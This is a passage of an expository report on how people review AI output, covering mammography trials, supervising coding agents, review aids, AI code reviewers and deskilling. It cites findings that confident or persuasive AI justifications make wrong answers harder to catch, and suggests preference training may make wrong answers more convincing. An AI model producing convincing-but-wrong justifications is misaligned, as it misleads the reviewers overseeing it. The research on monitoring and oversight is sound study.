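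Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The group screened with AI support needed 61,248 readings to find 338 cancers, or one for every 181 readings, while the standard group needed 109,692 readings to find 262, or one for every 419. The AI group had 772 false alarms, almost the same as the standard group's 765.

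The latest results concern cancers found between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found that the rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly did so, but it did not show a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 such cancers with AI support and 93 without, and says that many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method.

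The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the division of labour, because the software also showed readers the scores and marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 to 10. Readers turned these marks on after a first look without them. The researchers hoped that seeing the scores would make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms about low-risk ones. Radiologists were told to recall every woman in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

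Other trials have divided the work differently. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one in which a reader and AI found about as many cancers as two readers, and a Korean study in which a single reader found 13.8% more with AI support. The review pools these results with MASAI's but advises against using the pooled figure, because the studies addressed different questions.

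A radiologist read every image in MASAI, including those with low scores, so the trial doesn't show whether a hospital could safely leave the low-scoring images unread. Reading a random tenth of them would keep a check on the software and save about nine-tenths of the work, but it would probably miss five of the six cancers in that group. Missing that share of errors may be unacceptable in breast screening but acceptable in an office that handles routine letters.

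The low-risk label is also less reliable for cancers that radiologists tend to miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study of 1,254 cancers, found that AI gave the top score to 92.7% of the cancers detected at screening, but to only 40% of those that appeared between screenings. Some of the remaining 60% would not have been visible to anyone, but the score may still be less helpful for cases that experts overlook.

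Scoring a mammogram differs from judging the risk of a machine's own draft. The mammography software did not create the image it scored, whereas a language model that rates its own memo may repeat the misunderstanding that led to the mistake. The radiologists also had one question to answer, whether to recall the woman, while a memo can be wrong in dozens of ways or leave something out. The software's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with biopsy results for the cancers, and the trial used one version throughout. Few offices have comparable records of which drafts turned out to be faulty, and their models change every few months. MASAI is good evidence that allocating attention by risk can work when the risk score is good, but it doesn't show that anyone has a good risk score for legal memos or pull requests.

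### A missed fault is not always neglect

In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders studied how people divide their attention among instruments by having observers watch several dials whose needles moved at different speeds. He started from the sampling theorem, which gives how often one must look at a changing signal to reconstruct it. An observer must look about every five seconds at a needle that swings back and forth at most once every ten seconds, and more often at a faster one. Senders found that practised observers did look more often at the faster dials, but they looked at the slowest ones somewhat more often than the theory required and at the fastest ones less often.

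Neville Moray, who developed this work further, concluded that even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss things, because they can't look everywhere at once. A missed signal alone therefore doesn't show that a monitor or reviewer was complacent. One has to show that they looked less often than a sensible strategy would require.

The reviewer with twelve drafts passes this test. She expects 10 units of loss from the drafts she never opens, but no other use of the hour would do noticeably better. Her choice was therefore reasonable even if one of those drafts turns out badly. Her employer may have been unreasonable to give her only one hour, because a second would have removed another 4.7 units of loss.

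In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described complacency as a way of allocating attention that appears mainly when people have other tasks besides watching the machine. In the experiments they drew on, participants had to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation looked after the engines. When the automation had been consistently reliable, participants missed many of its failures, but they had no such trouble when watching the engines was their only task. Experts were also susceptible, and practice alone did not eliminate complacency.

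For developers, review usually competes with writing their own code. In the Microsoft survey, 28% said that review affects their other responsibilities at least half the time, and one interviewee said that developers keep asking when they are supposed to do their own work. Setting aside hours for review might free up time, but telling developers to be more vigilant would not. Scheduled review hours tied for first in the ranking of attention strategies, though that ranking may be weak evidence.

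Reviewers can reasonably skip a check when the likely loss is small, the time goes to something more valuable, and someone occasionally tests whether the loss really is small. Skipping becomes neglect when a reviewer's only reason for thinking the work is safe is that they haven't heard of any problems so far. A reviewer who never opens low-risk drafts and is never told about their faults won't hear of any problems even when the drafts are faulty.

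Skipping a check is worse when the reviewer then approves the work as if they had read it, because other people use that approval to decide how closely to look. Developers in the Microsoft study consider how many colleagues have reviewed a change, and how thoroughly, before deciding whether to review it too. If the first reviewer approves a change expecting the second to read it, and the second relies on that approval, the record shows two reviews of a change nobody has read. Reviewers can avoid this by adding a sentence that says which parts they read.

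### Watching agents while they work

A developer running four agents is more like Senders's observer than like an editor with four manuscripts, because the agents keep working while the developer looks elsewhere. How often the developer needs to check each agent depends on how quickly it can do damage and whether anyone can undo the damage.

A developer can supervise an agent by approving every action before it happens. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in an hour, only two of them harmful, and the developer spends 15 seconds on each request. The approvals take 50 minutes. Under those conditions people are likely to start approving by reflex, for the same reasons that rare errors are hard to catch in finished work. Each action can also look sensible even when the plan behind it is wrong.

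The other way is to let the agent run and step in when something seems off. This takes less time, but the developer has to notice the problem, and the agent may have moved on by then. If she looks every ten minutes, a mistake will go unseen for five minutes on average. Those five minutes waste only some work if the agent is editing a separate copy of the code, but if it can delete a customer database or send emails, a single mistake may do serious harm.

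Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with several hundred sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have become better at noticing trouble, but people who give up approvals would have to interrupt more often anyway to keep the same control, because they can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it. The figures don't show which group let more faults through.

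Some developers in the Microsoft study instead moved toward checking AI review comments individually. One had an AI agent that automatically posted comments on colleagues' changes until they complained that it was far too wordy. The agent now runs on the developer's own machine, and the developer sifts its comments before anyone else sees them. Another developer has an agent present its comments one at a time, then approves, rejects, skips or discusses each. In the survey, 46% of those asked about their use of AI in review said they select which AI-written comments to post, and 23% said they let the AI post them automatically. Approving each comment is practical because a review may produce fifteen of them, while a coding agent may take hundreds of actions.

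A mixed arrangement applies the same reasoning as in the case of the twelve drafts. The software asks for approval only before irreversible actions, and the developer checks everything else in the finished change. If ten of the 200 actions are irreversible, she can spend two minutes on each and still use less than half the time that approving everything would take. The arrangement depends on the software recognising which actions are irreversible, so she also needs to check a few randomly chosen actions that it let pass.

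## Which aids help reviewers, and which mislead them?

An aid helps reviewers if it lets them catch more faults, raise fewer false alarms or finish sooner, but many aids improve one of these while worsening another. For example, an explanation that makes reviewers more willing to accept everything saves time and prevents false alarms, but it also lets more faults through.

### Explanations and source passages

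Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Australia's national science agency, compared three common aids. They asked 162 members of the US public to check answers, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had told the system to produce some plausible mistakes, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, the second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation from a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

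| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. If c is the share of wrong answers that people catch, the share of correct judgments minus the share of accepted answers equals 0.3 × (2c − 1). For the explanation group, that difference is −5.7 percentage points, so c is about 41%.

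The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. They were also about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for explanations. The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept an answer, so they missed more wrong answers but rejected fewer right ones. These two effects nearly cancel out in overall accuracy.

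Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if the AI made fewer errors. Suppose only 5 of 100 answers were wrong and each group judged right and wrong answers as accurately as before. People with explanations would make about 5 mistakes, compared with 10 for those with the full article and 16 for those with passages. But 3 of those 5 mistakes would be wrong answers they accepted, while the other two groups would each accept only about one. An employer who counted only correct judgments would therefore choose explanations, the aid that lets the most wrong answers through.

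The effect of the aids also depended on the type of answer. For short facts such as a location, they made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with explanations. Passages also have a weakness here, because software that looks for text resembling the answer is unlikely to find what the answer left out. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which passages made people faster but also more likely to overlook key information.

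Professionals with a stake in the result might read more critically than these participants. The researchers also told the explanation group that a different AI would say whether it thought each answer was correct, but they had asked that AI to argue for each one. Explanations that argued both for and against an answer might mislead people less.

Experts can also be misled, though. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning from the AI made participants more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. When the AI gave only a verdict and it was wrong, tutors followed it 66% of the time and the public 76%.

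Explanations can help reviewers when they make checking an answer easier than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. The factors of a large number meet the condition because a reviewer can simply multiply them, but an explanation of why a legal strategy is sound usually doesn't, because the reviewer still has to assess the strategy.

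### When the reasoning itself is faulty

Many AI systems show the steps that led to their answer, which might help a reader find mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 online participants. Each saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its verdict. In most cases the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

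Participants reported an error in 69% of the reasoning chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invention and 39% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains. Those who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, so the 39% figure could understate how often readers would notice an important gap.

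Participants also reported errors less often when the AI used words such as "definitely" (about 41% of chains) than when its wording was neutral (47%). These percentages appear to include the sound chains, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Confident wording did not raise participants' stated trust, so asking reviewers how much they trust a system would not have revealed the effect.

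### Measuring whether a justification helps

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure called error verifiability. It compares two judgments of the same answer, one made without the model's justification and one made with it. The first judgment sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers accepted (FP), wrong answers rejected (TN), right answers rejected (FN) and right answers accepted (TP). The measure is the average, across the groups, of the share of judgments that are correct once the rater has the justification:

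v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

Suppose raters who see the justification correctly judge 30% of the wrong answers that were accepted at first and 80% of those that were rejected. They also correctly judge 60% of the right answers that were rejected at first and 98% of those that were accepted. The score is the average of these four rates, 0.67. Someone who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time and they are therefore 90% accurate overall.

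In a small human check, 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test judged answers to 40 competition-style problems, each rating eight answers without a justification and eight with one. They were correct 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each figure rests on about 152 judgments, so the gap is roughly four judgments and could easily be chance. The experiment mainly tested whether AI raters could stand in for people. Agreement between AI and human raters was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, which most researchers would call moderate.

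All the paper's results about better models come from those AI raters. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower on verifiability, mostly because raters had more trouble with their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training models on people's preferences makes wrong answers sound more convincing. Accurate models may instead fail mainly on harder questions, where anyone would find the mistakes harder to spot. Sorting answers by the first judgment corrects for only part of this effect.

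Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help, and neither did making the model sound less certain when its confidence was low. The two methods that worked added new information. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative attempts and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised it by 0.03 to 0.09. The gains are modest, but they suggest that reviewers should ask for a page reference, a test result or an alternative answer rather than a better-written explanation.

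### Judging first

Reviewers can also form a rough answer of their own before reading the AI's, as the physician did in the invented example of a portal message about ibuprofen. *From Tool to Teammate*, the best trial of a similar procedure, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. Accuracy was 82% among those who gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's and 85% among those who saw the AI's first, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians with their usual resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, so following it generally helped, and the trial provides little evidence on whether judging first protects people when the AI is wrong.

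Trials that looked at wrong AI advice have had mixed results on whether it helps to make people think before accepting it. *AI Watchdog* reports that in simple one-off decisions, making people commit to a judgment first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, three methods of making people think first all failed.

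Reviewers who make their own judgment before seeing the AI's can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. They gave their own first estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's, and they moved toward the AI's figure whether or not it was better. Time pressure increased the AI's influence. *First Impressions* (2026) found a clearer benefit from seeing the AI's output second, in a study of online shoppers. An AI summary of product reviews often left shoppers' opinions unchanged if they had already read the reviews, but had much more influence if they saw it first.

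The drawbacks are effort and irritation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating. None of the trials above tested anything as brief as the three points the physician noted for the ibuprofen reply.

### Going to the source

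The comparison by Irons and colleagues gives the best available estimate of how much reviewers gain from reading the original document. Reviewers reading the full article instead of an AI explanation took about 20 seconds longer per answer, or 34 minutes per hundred answers, and caught about 10 more of the 30 wrong answers in each hundred. Each additional error caught took about three and a half minutes, but it would take about 20 minutes if only 5 answers in 100 were wrong.

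Everyone in that experiment could see the AI's answer while they read. Reviewers would check more independently if they looked up the study's location before opening the AI's answer. This might help most with lists and summaries, where a reviewer who starts from the AI's version may check every item without noticing that one is missing.

### Checklists, planted errors and smaller pieces

There seems to be no published trial of a checklist that asks human reviewers of machine output to look for omissions. The nearest evidence comes from AI checkers. Park and colleagues gave them the same faulty reasoning with different instructions:

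| Instruction to the AI checker | Omissions caught | Sound chains flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A general request to find errors | 31% | 20% |
| A list of the possible types of error | 79% | 20% |
| A request aimed specifically at omissions | 90% | 50% |

Suppose 20 of 100 drafts have an omission. The list of error types would raise the number caught from 6 to 16 without adding a false alarm. The request aimed at omissions would catch 2 more but add 24 more false alarms. Human reviewers may respond differently, but the result favours a checklist that names several kinds of fault over one that repeatedly prompts for omissions.

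Managers could also slip faulty drafts into reviewers' queues and later tell reviewers which ones they missed. This would give reviewers feedback they rarely get in ordinary work, but no trial appears to have tested it with experts reviewing machine output. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned after each question whether the AI had been right adjusted how far they relied on it within a few rounds. However, someone can learn that a model is often wrong without learning to recognise its mistakes.

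Planted errors would also measure what share of faults a reviewer catches. With 50 planted errors and a true catch rate of 70%, the estimate would typically fall within about 13 percentage points of the truth. Checking those 50 drafts at five minutes each would take the reviewer just over four hours, and someone would also have to invent realistic faults. The software would have to remove each planted draft before it could reach a patient or customer, and the reviewer would get practice only on the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

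Dividing work into smaller pieces has better evidence behind it, although the benefit depends on what is divided. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) split an AI's advice into parts and found that this changed how often people followed it but did not detectably improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the rejected advice was right.

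Dividing the work itself looks more promising. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which people verified an AI's data analysis better when the system had broken it into steps and assumptions they could edit. Neither result shows that ten small changes are easier to review than one large one, since a fault may lie in how the changes fit together.

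### What reviewers want from the author

The author of a change can supply aids as well. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about how they review pull requests written by people and by AI, and 61% said they need more evidence before approving AI-written ones. The researchers also asked which two things would be most useful to have before starting a review:

| Supplied with the change | Human-written | AI-written |
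|---|---|---|
| A clear statement of its purpose and constraints | 70% | 48% |
| A test or small example that reproduces the problem | 45% | 38% |
| Smaller changes submitted in stages | 40% | 34% |
| A summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 12% | 36% |
| A statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16% | 34% |

Only the first and the last two differences were statistically significant. The fall in the first row does not necessarily mean that purpose matters less in AI-written code, because respondents could pick only two items and more of them picked disclosure or ownership. Respondents apparently wanted somebody to say that they understood the code, since simply naming a maintainer was no more popular for AI-written changes than for human-written ones.

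Respondents also treated tests differently depending on whether a human or an AI wrote the code. For human-written changes, 41% said that tests covering the risky behaviour most often persuade them to approve, compared with 24% for AI-written changes. Yet more said they would run or inspect the tests on AI-written code (65% against 52%). Both answers make sense if the same AI may have written the code and the tests. For AI-written changes, 55% said they rely mainly on reasoning through the critical cases themselves, about twice the share for human-written ones.

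A fifth of respondents said they check difficult AI-written logic by rewriting part of it, which loses much of the time the AI saved. These habits are self-reported, and nobody measured whether the extra evidence helped these reviewers catch more faults.

### AI as the first reviewer

Companies increasingly have an AI system review a code change before any person does. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The company reported that CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and that people working with it caught about as many as the model alone while reporting fewer bugs that did not exist. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) still judged the models of its day too unreliable to review code without people.

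Current models still miss many subtle faults. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

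Across all 810 reviews, the models rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones. More effort helped. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no setting accepted fewer. Reviews cost an average of about 9 cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku, the smallest model.

Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six agent-written Django changes that pass the ordinary tests is wrong, or 167 in every 1,000. At their average rates, the AI reviewers would reject 69 of those 167 along with 71 correct changes, so about half of their rejections would be false alarms. About 11.4% of the changes they accepted would still be faulty, down from 16.7% before review, which makes them a useful first filter that costs a few cents but a poor final check.

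Of the 55 labels marking a change as wrong, 32 are open to dispute because the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Without those cases, the study no longer supports its conclusions about effort. The first author's company, Trust My Bot, uses AI review to decide which changes go through, so it had no obvious reason to want poor results. Most importantly for comparing aids, no human reviewed the same 90 changes.

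In everyday use, AI reviewers tend to comment on different things than people do. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) classified 2,000 AI reviews and found that 31% of their content concerned best practices and standards, more than four times the human share. Security made up 2%, compared with 19% for human reviewers, and the AI also raised correctness much less often than people did. When it did raise security or correctness, engineers acted on its comments about as often as on human ones.

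*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that developers accepted 36.4% of about 31,000 comments posted by the review tool CodeRabbit up to September 2025. This rate gives a rough idea of how many comments developers find worthwhile, but the tool's precision could be higher or lower, because developers can reject a correct but trivial suggestion or accept a wrong one.

### People and AI reviewing together

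An AI reviewer adds the most when people have reviewed the work only lightly. In *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 82% of an AI system's findings were new when human reviewers had left three comments or fewer. When people had left ten or more, about half of its findings matched theirs. The system also missed 156 problems that people had raised, some of which required knowledge of the project's conventions. The paper reports no false alarms, but its authors judged this themselves.

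AI reviewers will also do tedious checks that experts skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which the AI had found a possible error. If the error was real, the paper's core data were wrong. But the scientists found several of the AI's claims about code hard to verify. One expert checked some of these claims with another AI system and admitted to not going through the code by hand for a different claim.

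Each suggestion gives the human reviewer something else to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which software turned reviewers' comments into proposed fixes. Reviewers who saw the fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. When the team hid the fixes behind a click, the delay disappeared. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the problem Microsoft developers met most often was incomplete comments from the AI. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to have the AI's review up front, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

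*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI with a human as the first of two readers. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than a colleague. But the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI first and 85.0% with a human first. The paper also describes another trial, in which AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved the number of independent readings without reducing the number of cancers found, but 38% more cases needed arbitration.

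A second reader can't correct errors that it shares with the first. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes this point about photographs of the retina and recommends choosing an AI's threshold to suit the people it works with. A sensitive AI could complement cautious specialists who rarely report disease. Shared errors also limit an AI that reviews AI-written code, since models often make the same mistakes.

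### Should a person have to review the code at all?

Some software firms now forbid human code review and rely on tests and AI agents. Guidance from Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, and from OWASP, a software security non-profit, instead requires human review. Rahman and colleagues report that open-source projects with AI policies generally permit AI help but ask for disclosure, human involvement and accountability.

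One argument for removing human reviewers is that some of them do little. At the company that He and colleagues studied, many human approvals came without a comment, and reviewing a smaller share of changes did not visibly increase reversals. In the AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues examined, people commented on specific lines in only 3% to 7% of the changes from the accounts that submitted the most. Mandatory approval causes delay and gives false reassurance when nobody reads the change. Firms can also argue that tests run on every change, whereas people get tired.

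Every change in the Django experiment had passed its tests, yet the AI reviewers accepted most of the wrong ones. Advocates of human review can cite this result, along with how rarely AI reviews mention security. But the experiment doesn't show that a person would do better, because human reviewers might have accepted just as many of the wrong changes.

The two sides may also have different software in mind. A firm that runs its own service can often undo a bad change within minutes. An operating system like Debian runs on machines its makers don't control, and some owners will be slow to install a fix, so a miss rate that the firm could tolerate might be unacceptable for Debian.

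A randomised trial could settle much of this. A company would send every change through its tests and AI reviewers, then randomly assign half of them to also get a human reviewer. It would record review time and follow both groups for at least a year, counting outages, security holes and serious defects. Suppose 2% of changes would cause a serious fault without human review and 1% with it. The trial would need about 2,300 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The company He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so a company that size could collect enough changes quickly, but the faults would take much longer to surface. Changes to one program also affect each other, so it would be safer to randomise whole projects, which requires more data.

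Companies could start with a simpler record of the serious faults that human reviewers find after the tests and AI reviewers have approved a change. If people spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 changes and find five such faults, they spend about 67 hours per fault. That would be too long for a fault the company can reverse in minutes, but worthwhile for one that would have exposed customers' medical records. Human review could therefore be worthwhile for some parts of a program and not others. A project that requires human review because someone has to answer for the change would still have that reason if reviewers found nothing.

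## Can people who mostly review keep the ability to judge?

A company that relies on human reviewers needs them to keep finding faults for years. They may get worse at it within a day because they are tired, or over months because they no longer practise the work they check. New reviewers may never learn to judge the work if machines were already writing the drafts when they started. People often call all of this "deskilling", but the problems need different remedies, since rest helps a tired lawyer but doesn't teach a junior one to read a contract.

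### Tired by the afternoon

The most widely reported research on tiredness comes from Boston Consulting Group. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 1,488 US workers at large companies. The survey took place in January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. "Brain fry" is the paper's term for mental fatigue from excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced it.

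Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Fortune, 2026). Some respondents also said they made more small mistakes.

These are associations in a single survey, and people who oversee a lot of AI work may have more demanding jobs anyway. Reading drafts also does not explain how the figures vary between professions. The CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, notes that marketing staff reported the most brain fry and legal staff very little, although legal work involves a lot of close reading. Legal staff may have been using AI less. Workers who gave AI their routine tasks reported less burnout but not less mental fatigue, perhaps because they kept the tiring tasks.

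Nobody in this research measured whether tired reviewers miss more errors. An employer could find out by planting errors in work reviewed at different times of day. If reviewers caught 70% of planted errors in the morning and 50% late in the afternoon, about 93 errors at each time would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten reviewers could split each set of 93, with nine or ten errors each.

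### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence that experts lose an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

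*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after clinics started using it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the additional growths they missed were probably less dangerous.

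A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the extra examinations mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones, although the drop in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex.

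Two other results in the study make lost skill a less convincing explanation. In the later period, detection with AI was only 25.3%, lower than the earlier rate without AI. That decline could be chance, but a heavier workload or different patients would lower detection both with and without AI. The fall in detection without AI was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women account for about two-thirds of the drop. Unusually high rates tend to move back toward the average on their own, which Budzyń and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the large drops at the two centres that started highest.

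### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopy. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

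| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI use were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69, which is below that range, but its confidence interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps the first, so the two results are not clearly incompatible.

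The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they paid little attention to the software, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it. The timing also differed, because researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work during a period when the doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in Poland may fade once doctors stop using AI.

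A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), came closer to the Polish arrangement. It examined three years at a centre where half the endoscopy rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But doctors may improve through experience over three years, which could hide a loss. Sánchez still classes the Polish finding as an early signal, though the Polish study is the only study of retained skill which that review appraises. In a 2025 reply to letters about *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and two co-authors also describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

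Unaided performance can fall without any loss of skill. Liu, Christian and Dumbalska (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. After brief help from AI, participants did worse on their own and gave up more often. A short session is unlikely to have destroyed their ability to do mathematics, so they probably tried less hard. The Polish doctors may similarly have searched less thoroughly because they were used to the software's marks. A doctor could correct that habit much faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

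### Learning a library with the answers to hand

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who had not yet learned the skill. Shen carried out the experiment on an Anthropic research fellowship. 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had at least seven years' programming experience. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

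The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was largest on debugging, the part of the quiz closest to reviewing. The AI group was not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant, with very different results:

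| Use of the assistant | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Generating code, then working to understand it | 86% | 24 |
| Asking for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 |
| Asking conceptual questions | 65% | 22 |
| Delegating the tasks | 39% | 19.5 |
| Relying on AI more as the work went on | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asking AI to debug | 24% | 31 |

The people with the highest scores did something close to careful review. But the AI group had only 26 members, about four for each pattern. They also chose their own approach, so those who stopped to understand the code may already have been better programmers or more interested in the library. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

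### Turkish pupils and the two tutors

In a field experiment at a Turkish secondary school, Bastani and colleagues (2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*) had nearly a thousand pupils practise mathematics with one of two AI tutors or with no AI. One tutor worked like an ordinary chatbot and would give the answer, while the other gave hints that teachers had helped to design.

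During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hint tutor scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. The chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI, while the hint tutor largely avoided this harm, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also reports. But the hint tutor group did no better on the exam than pupils who had practised without AI.

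A manager who sees only a junior employee's AI-assisted work is like a teacher who sees only pupils' scores on assisted mathematics practice. The work may be excellent even if the employee learns nothing from it. Trainee lawyers are very different from pupils learning mathematics, but in both cases it is hard to judge someone's skill from assisted work.

### Producing and reading

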